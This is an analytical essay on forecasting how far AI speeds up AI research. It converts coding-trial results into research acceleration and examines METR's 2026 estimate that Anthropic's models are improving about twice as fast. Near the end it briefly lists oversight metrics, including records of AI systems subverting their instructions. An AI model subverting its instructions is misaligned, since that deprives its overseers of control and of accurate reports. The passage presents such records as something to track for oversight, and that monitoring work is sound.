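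| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Faster progress, with people still central |

Toner and colleagues found that both optimists and sceptics about AI-accelerated research could explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a lack of general intelligence, while optimists see poor software that someone will soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, optimists expect this to speed up the automation of the rest, while sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is just reaching the next obstacle sooner.

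Optimists and sceptics can also interpret evidence about productivity differently. Toner and colleagues mention the finding that AI can slow developers down, then report that staff at AI companies use it heavily anyway. One successful researcher told the workshop that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours. An optimist can attribute the slowdown to old tools, while a sceptic can object that the researcher was describing well-chosen tasks.

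The two sides can disagree without either being irrational. A trial result should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one view than the other. Suppose a trial has a 70% chance of finding a coding speedup of at least three times if the fast view is right, and a 60% chance if the slow view is right. Someone who starts out evenly split should move only to 54% in favour of the fast view after seeing that result. Most coding trials do similarly little to separate the two views, because both sides expect AI to get better at coding.

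Other observations would separate the views better. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work as AI automates the old kinds. If they do, that would favour the expanding pie view. They also suggest comparing how much computing power companies give to experiments designed mainly by AI and to those designed mainly by people, as a sign of how far managers trust AI's research judgement.

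### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

A forecaster can make it harder to explain a trial result away by writing down beforehand what each possible result would imply. For example, before learning the outcome, the forecasters in the biology study estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage, and how various trial results would change that estimate.

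Three months later, 65 of them saw the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future laboratory trial in which AI raised novices' success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, they gave a median risk of 0.7%, roughly double their original estimate.

Forecasts of AI research usually lack this conversion from a trial result to the real target. The forecasters' views also converged after the trial, but Parry and colleagues had shown them one another's estimates as well as the results, so the trial may not explain all of the convergence.

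### A forecast from end to end

For AI research, the formulas linking coding speed to progress provide an exchange rate. The example below is illustrative. It assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that experiment compute stays fixed. It uses the Cobb-Douglas formulas with Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55. If g is the speed ratio for coding, the researcher uplift is g^0.5 and

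rate of research = (g^0.5)^0.55 = g^0.275

| Coding speed ratio | Researcher uplift | Rate of research | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.88 | 1.59 |

The last column allows for the one-third of progress that Greenblatt attributes to larger training runs. A forecast of better algorithms alone should use the rate of research instead, which increases by factors of about 1.05, 1.35 and 1.9 when coding speeds up by factors of 1.2, 3 and 10.

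Each step shrinks differences in coding speed. If the ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.2, a threefold range, the rate of research is between 1.16 and 1.57, a 1.35-fold range. Even applying METR's 0.84 directly to a laboratory would lower the rate of research by only about 5%. Whether early-2025 tools helped or hindered programmers therefore has little direct bearing on how fast AI was progressing at the time.

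### Which study would narrow the forecast most

In the next table, one input varies at a time while the others keep their example values. Each entry is the highest resulting rate of research divided by the lowest, so an entry of 1 would mean the input makes no difference.

| Input and range | Coding speed near 1.2 | Near 3 | Near 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding speed, threefold range | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
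| Share of time spent coding, 30% to 70% | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1.66 |
| Labour exponent, 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Speed ratio for other work, 1 to 2 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

When AI barely speeds up coding, measuring that speedup is the best use of a researcher's time. When AI makes coding three times as fast, coding speed is still the most important single input, but only narrowly. Varying the other three inputs together moves the rate of research from 1.10 to 1.98, a much wider range than varying coding speed alone produces. Once coding is more than about four times as fast, the share of time spent on it matters more than a threefold uncertainty about its speed. At slightly higher speeds, the labour exponent also matters more than coding speed.

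Another trial of outside programmers would narrow the forecast very little. If AI's effect varies between settings as much as it did in the four earlier programming trials, knowing the average effect exactly would still leave a 2.8-fold prediction interval for any one laboratory, barely narrower than the threefold range in the example. A trial inside the laboratory, as precise as METR's first trial, would cut the range for coding speed to about 1.4-fold and the range for the rate of research to 1.09-fold.

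The easiest improvement is probably a good record of how researchers spent their time before they relied on AI, which doesn't require a group working without AI. If coding is about ten times as fast as before, knowing its share of research time to within five percentage points would cut that share's effect on the forecast from 1.66-fold to 1.14-fold. Someone would first have to define coding. One study cited by Toner and colleagues divides AI research into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating and studying other people's work, and researchers may write code for several of these.

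Estimating the labour exponent precisely would require a more disruptive experiment that randomises teams' staff and computing power. Companies have little reason to run it for outside forecasters, although they could learn something useful about their own budgets.

The forecast could be most wrong about AI's effect on work other than coding. The table's range of 1 to 2 for this effect is a guess, because no trial has measured it for AI researchers. If AI made all their work three times as fast, instead of only the coding, the rate of research would rise from 1.35 to 1.83, almost as much as if coding alone became ten times as fast. A trial could give research scientists the same past results and a fixed computing budget, randomly allow some of them to use AI, and compare how much each group's chosen experiments improve a model. This would be slower and noisier than timing bug fixes, but it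 would measure AI's effect on the choice of experiments, which further coding trials cannot measure.

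## Acceleration measured inside an AI company

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to directly measuring what forecasters use trials to predict. METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and tried to work out how much of the change came from AI, rather than timing people on tasks and converting the result into progress. This avoids most of the steps needed to get from a trial result to a forecast, but the cause of the change is much harder to establish than in a trial.

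### What METR could see and publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

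The data covered unreleased models, but METR's staff did not try these models themselves. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to them, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Without it, readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

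Bot Mutiny mentions two other problems. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

### The estimate

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

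observed acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees gained access. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads a recent gain of about 29 points a year from METR's chart. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier gain was about 15 points a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
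|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The estimate varies more with the choice of analysis than with random error in the scores, so the 95% interval overstates its precision. METR's staff also did not fully agree on its overall judgement, which draws on the redacted evidence as well.

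Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR gives for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's scores may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent change look too large. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. In that case, the index measures their progress poorly, and 1.9 is the better figure for Anthropic.

### Why this is not a trial

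METR compared Anthropic with its own past, a design called an interrupted time series, because there was no AI-free version of the company to serve as a control. The observed acceleration equals research acceleration only if Anthropic would have kept improving at its old pace without AI.

Other AI companies can't serve as a control group either. They use AI for research too, so subtracting their acceleration from Anthropic's would remove part of the effect METR wanted to measure.

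Attributing the acceleration to AI therefore depends on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Hiring is harder to dismiss. dprkay points out that 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor. However, steady staff growth already contributed to the earlier pace, so hiring could explain the change only if the company began adding researchers faster or choosing much better ones. Another of the quoted researchers favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

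METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors contributed to the speedup in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

If P is the observed acceleration and a is the share of it due to AI, then

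research acceleration = P / [1 + (1 − a)(P − 1)]

The denominator is the pace Anthropic would have now without AI, as a multiple of its old pace.

| Observed acceleration | Half due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 3 |

METR's central figures of 2 and 80% give a research acceleration of 1.67. This would be too low if AI was already helping before October 2025, because the earlier pace would include some of its effect. If AI was already speeding up progress by 10%, the figure would be about 1.8.

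### Objections to the estimate

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus series. If so, the jump might not be repeated, and later models might improve more slowly. Based on the approximate slopes in METR's chart, a single 14-point jump would raise a normal year's gain from 15 points to 29 even if research had not sped up.

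But after a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a one-off jump is a defensible reading of the public models alone, but that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. METR also rejects a jump with no change in slope. A jump combined with a steeper slope remains possible. When dprkay refitted the chart with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from the new model. So a larger model may explain part of the acceleration, but probably not most of it.

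I find no equally good public answer to a different objection.

 

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credits coding agents with that change, because agents then were not good enough. Anthropic's scores show a single break of similar size about a year later, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

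METR accepts that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason progress is still fast a year later. Its reasons are redacted. The continued fast pace is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI's scores also kept rising at a steady, faster rate after 2024. If Anthropic's scores started rising even faster without another new training method, that would be much better evidence that AI is responsible. dprkay suspects this has begun, with an acceleration of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 more recently, but the error bars on the scores are too large to confirm it.

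Tuning to benchmarks could also inflate the estimate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks than for the ones Epoch uses. But nostalgebraist also sees Anthropic's acceleration in the ordinary Epoch index. That makes a flaw specific to AECI less likely, although tuning to widely used benchmarks would raise both scores. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many benchmarks in its index, which makes further progress harder to measure.

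All these benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a computer program or language model can grade these tasks, and that METR doesn't know whether "messy" tasks show the same acceleration. Developers can train models directly on tasks with automatic grading, so progress on those tasks could easily be faster. If messy tasks make up half of what matters and models are improving on them at the old pace, the overall acceleration is 1.5 instead of 2.

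### What it shows about other companies

Anthropic invited METR in, and a company that volunteers for an assessment may differ from the rest. The same problem arose with the first electricity companies to send Opower's letters. Anthropic specialises in coding models and its staff use them heavily, so it may gain more from AI than most of its competitors. The 1.4 figure for all developers doesn't measure their use of AI in research, and it includes Anthropic's own models.

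Pretraining loss may offer a better comparison. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

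Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it could help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If reasoning training alone caused Anthropic's acceleration, its models' losses should have kept falling at about their old rate. A faster fall would suggest improvements in pretraining, which reasoning training can't explain, but it wouldn't show that AI had made them. An unchanged rate wouldn't rule out AI's help either, since AI could be speeding up the reinforcement learning work.

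### Earlier expectations and Anthropic's threshold

METR's estimate is well above what some forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's estimates were closer to METR's result.

| Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
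| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Below 2 |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2 |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote | At least 1.5 |
| METR, November 2026 | About 2 |

Greenblatt's forecast is not clearly wrong. If the true observed acceleration is the all-developer figure of 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, the research acceleration is 1.30, the top of Greenblatt's range.

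According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa describes a private version of the report that was less confident. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

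The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either number. The gap attracted attention because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

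The second condition is fairly easy to satisfy, because it only requires AI to be a plausible cause. The first is a close call, because METR's confidence interval implies roughly even odds that the index is rising more than twice as fast as before. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities overall. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

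### From doubled progress to researchers' uplift

Cotra works backward from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. Let w be the share of progress that used to come from better algorithms, with the rest coming from more training compute. If compute grows as before and overall progress doubles, algorithms must improve at

(1 + w) / w

times their old rate. This is 2.5 if w is two-thirds and 3 if it is a half. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

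Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so researchers' speed has to rise by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. That gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that it might need to be about 10 after several months.

Cotra notes that this figure of 10 is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. According to EconoTimes, the staff figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR gave limited weight because staff had put little thought into their answers. Staff may also have been reporting uplift on new tasks rather than uplift in value. The agreement between 10 and 12 therefore only weakly supports either number.

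Cotra's estimate is sensitive to the size of the acceleration. The next table gives the uplift needed at the start of the acceleration, assuming that algorithms supply two-thirds of progress and that labour and experiment compute have equal weights.

| Observed acceleration | Uplift if AI caused all of it | Uplift if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
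| 3 | 16 | 6.3 |

The lower figures are much easier to reconcile with other evidence. Kwa estimated an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents in the second quarter of 2026, before the newest models and without counting AI's help with other work. An uplift of 3.7 a few months later would be unsurprising, but an uplift of 10 would require a very rapid change. If faster coding were the only cause and coding used to take half of researchers' time, even 3.7 would require them to code about 14 times as fast as before, and no trial of programmers has found an average speedup close to that.

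The adjustment for diminishing returns is even less certain. Suppose, as in the earlier example of research that gets steadily harder, that research effort has to triple every year to maintain a steady pace, and that staff and computing power would have grown fast enough to do this without AI. If AI then supplies all the extra effort, the uplift needed to keep algorithms improving k times as fast for t years is

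uplift = [k × 3^((k − 1)t)]²

| Time at the faster pace | Uplift for k = 2 | Uplift for k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6.3 |
| 3 months | 6.9 | 14 |
| 6 months | 12 | 32 |
| 1 year | 36 | 169 |

Cotra's figure of 10 fits these assumptions if AI has been driving the faster pace for two to five months, but not if AI alone has sustained a doubling since October 2025. That would require uplifts far larger than even Anthropic's staff report. Either AI became the main cause only recently, or improvements have not been getting harder to find as quickly as this model assumes. Reasoning training could explain both if it caused the early acceleration and opened up a new set of easy improvements.

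### Which links the finding strengthens

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what the assessment implies about the feedback loop in which better models provide more research labour, which increases total research effort and leads to better models. Davidson treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself.

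Davidson's view changed most on the first step, where a moderate rise in the capability index seems to have produced a large increase in effective research labour. That inference depends directly on METR's attribution to AI, so anyone persuaded by nostalgebraist should change their mind much less.

On the second step, Davidson argues that extra labour has already about doubled the pace of progress without computing power limiting the gain, and that this rules out the strictest views about compute bottlenecks.

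If the elasticity between labour and compute is 0.5, research can become at most 2.2 times as fast. By a rough calculation, if AI caused all of a doubling in overall progress, research would have to be 2.5 times as fast, which exceeds that limit. If AI caused 80% of the doubling, research would be 1.9 times as fast because of AI, which is possible with an uplift of about 8. With an observed acceleration of 1.4, an uplift of 2.2 would be enough. The assessment is therefore strong evidence against an elasticity near zero but only weak evidence against 0.5.

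Davidson agrees that computing power could become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover or use them without larger training runs. METR found no bottleneck that it expected to stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

Davidson considers the third step, from research effort to better models, slightly stronger because reasoning training made progress easier. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has more reason to accept this explanation, since something must have made progress faster. But a new training method may be a one-off gain, and the acceleration it caused would not show that the next method will be as productive.

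### Measures that would track the links

METR had to reconstruct much of this afterwards from data that Anthropic chose to share. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track continuously. Several would give evidence about particular links between a trial and a forecast.

| Metric | Link it would help observe |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on AI research tasks | Old tools to new |
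| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Trial sample to other people and tasks, and old tools to new |
| Staff surveys of productivity | Time to value |
| How researchers divide their time | Time to value |
| AI's use in high-stakes decisions | Time to value, by showing whether AI helps with judgement as well as coding |
| Number of researchers | Labour to research output |
| Capital's share of research spending | Labour to research output |
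| How a company divides its computing power | Labour to research output, and research output to the pace of progress |

The metrics correspond only approximately to the links, because Chan and colleagues designed them to track automation and oversight rather than to extend trial results. Other metrics in the set are mainly about oversight. They include records of AI systems subverting their instructions, checks on how many AI errors reviewers missed, and lists of what AI systems are allowed to do.

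A company can fairly easily collect data on its headcount, capital's share of its spending and how it divides its computing power. Together these would show whether Anthropic's progress sped up when it hired faster or moved chips to experiments, which are two of the rival explanations for METR's result. Capital's share would also be evidence about the labour exponent. Recording how researchers spend their time takes more work, and randomised comparisons take the most.

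Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics in combination because none of them tracks automation perfectly. A rise in self-reported productivity would be more convincing if researchers also spent less time coding and AI made more of the important decisions. Companies could report commercially sensitive data confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals. Outside researchers could use public sources to estimate headcount and the division of computing power.

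Anthropic has begun publishing some measures of its own. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. The first and third measures overlap with the proposals from Chan and colleagues. Outsiders cannot yet verify the reported allocation of computing power. The check that Anthropic dropped during METR's assessment covered a similar subject.
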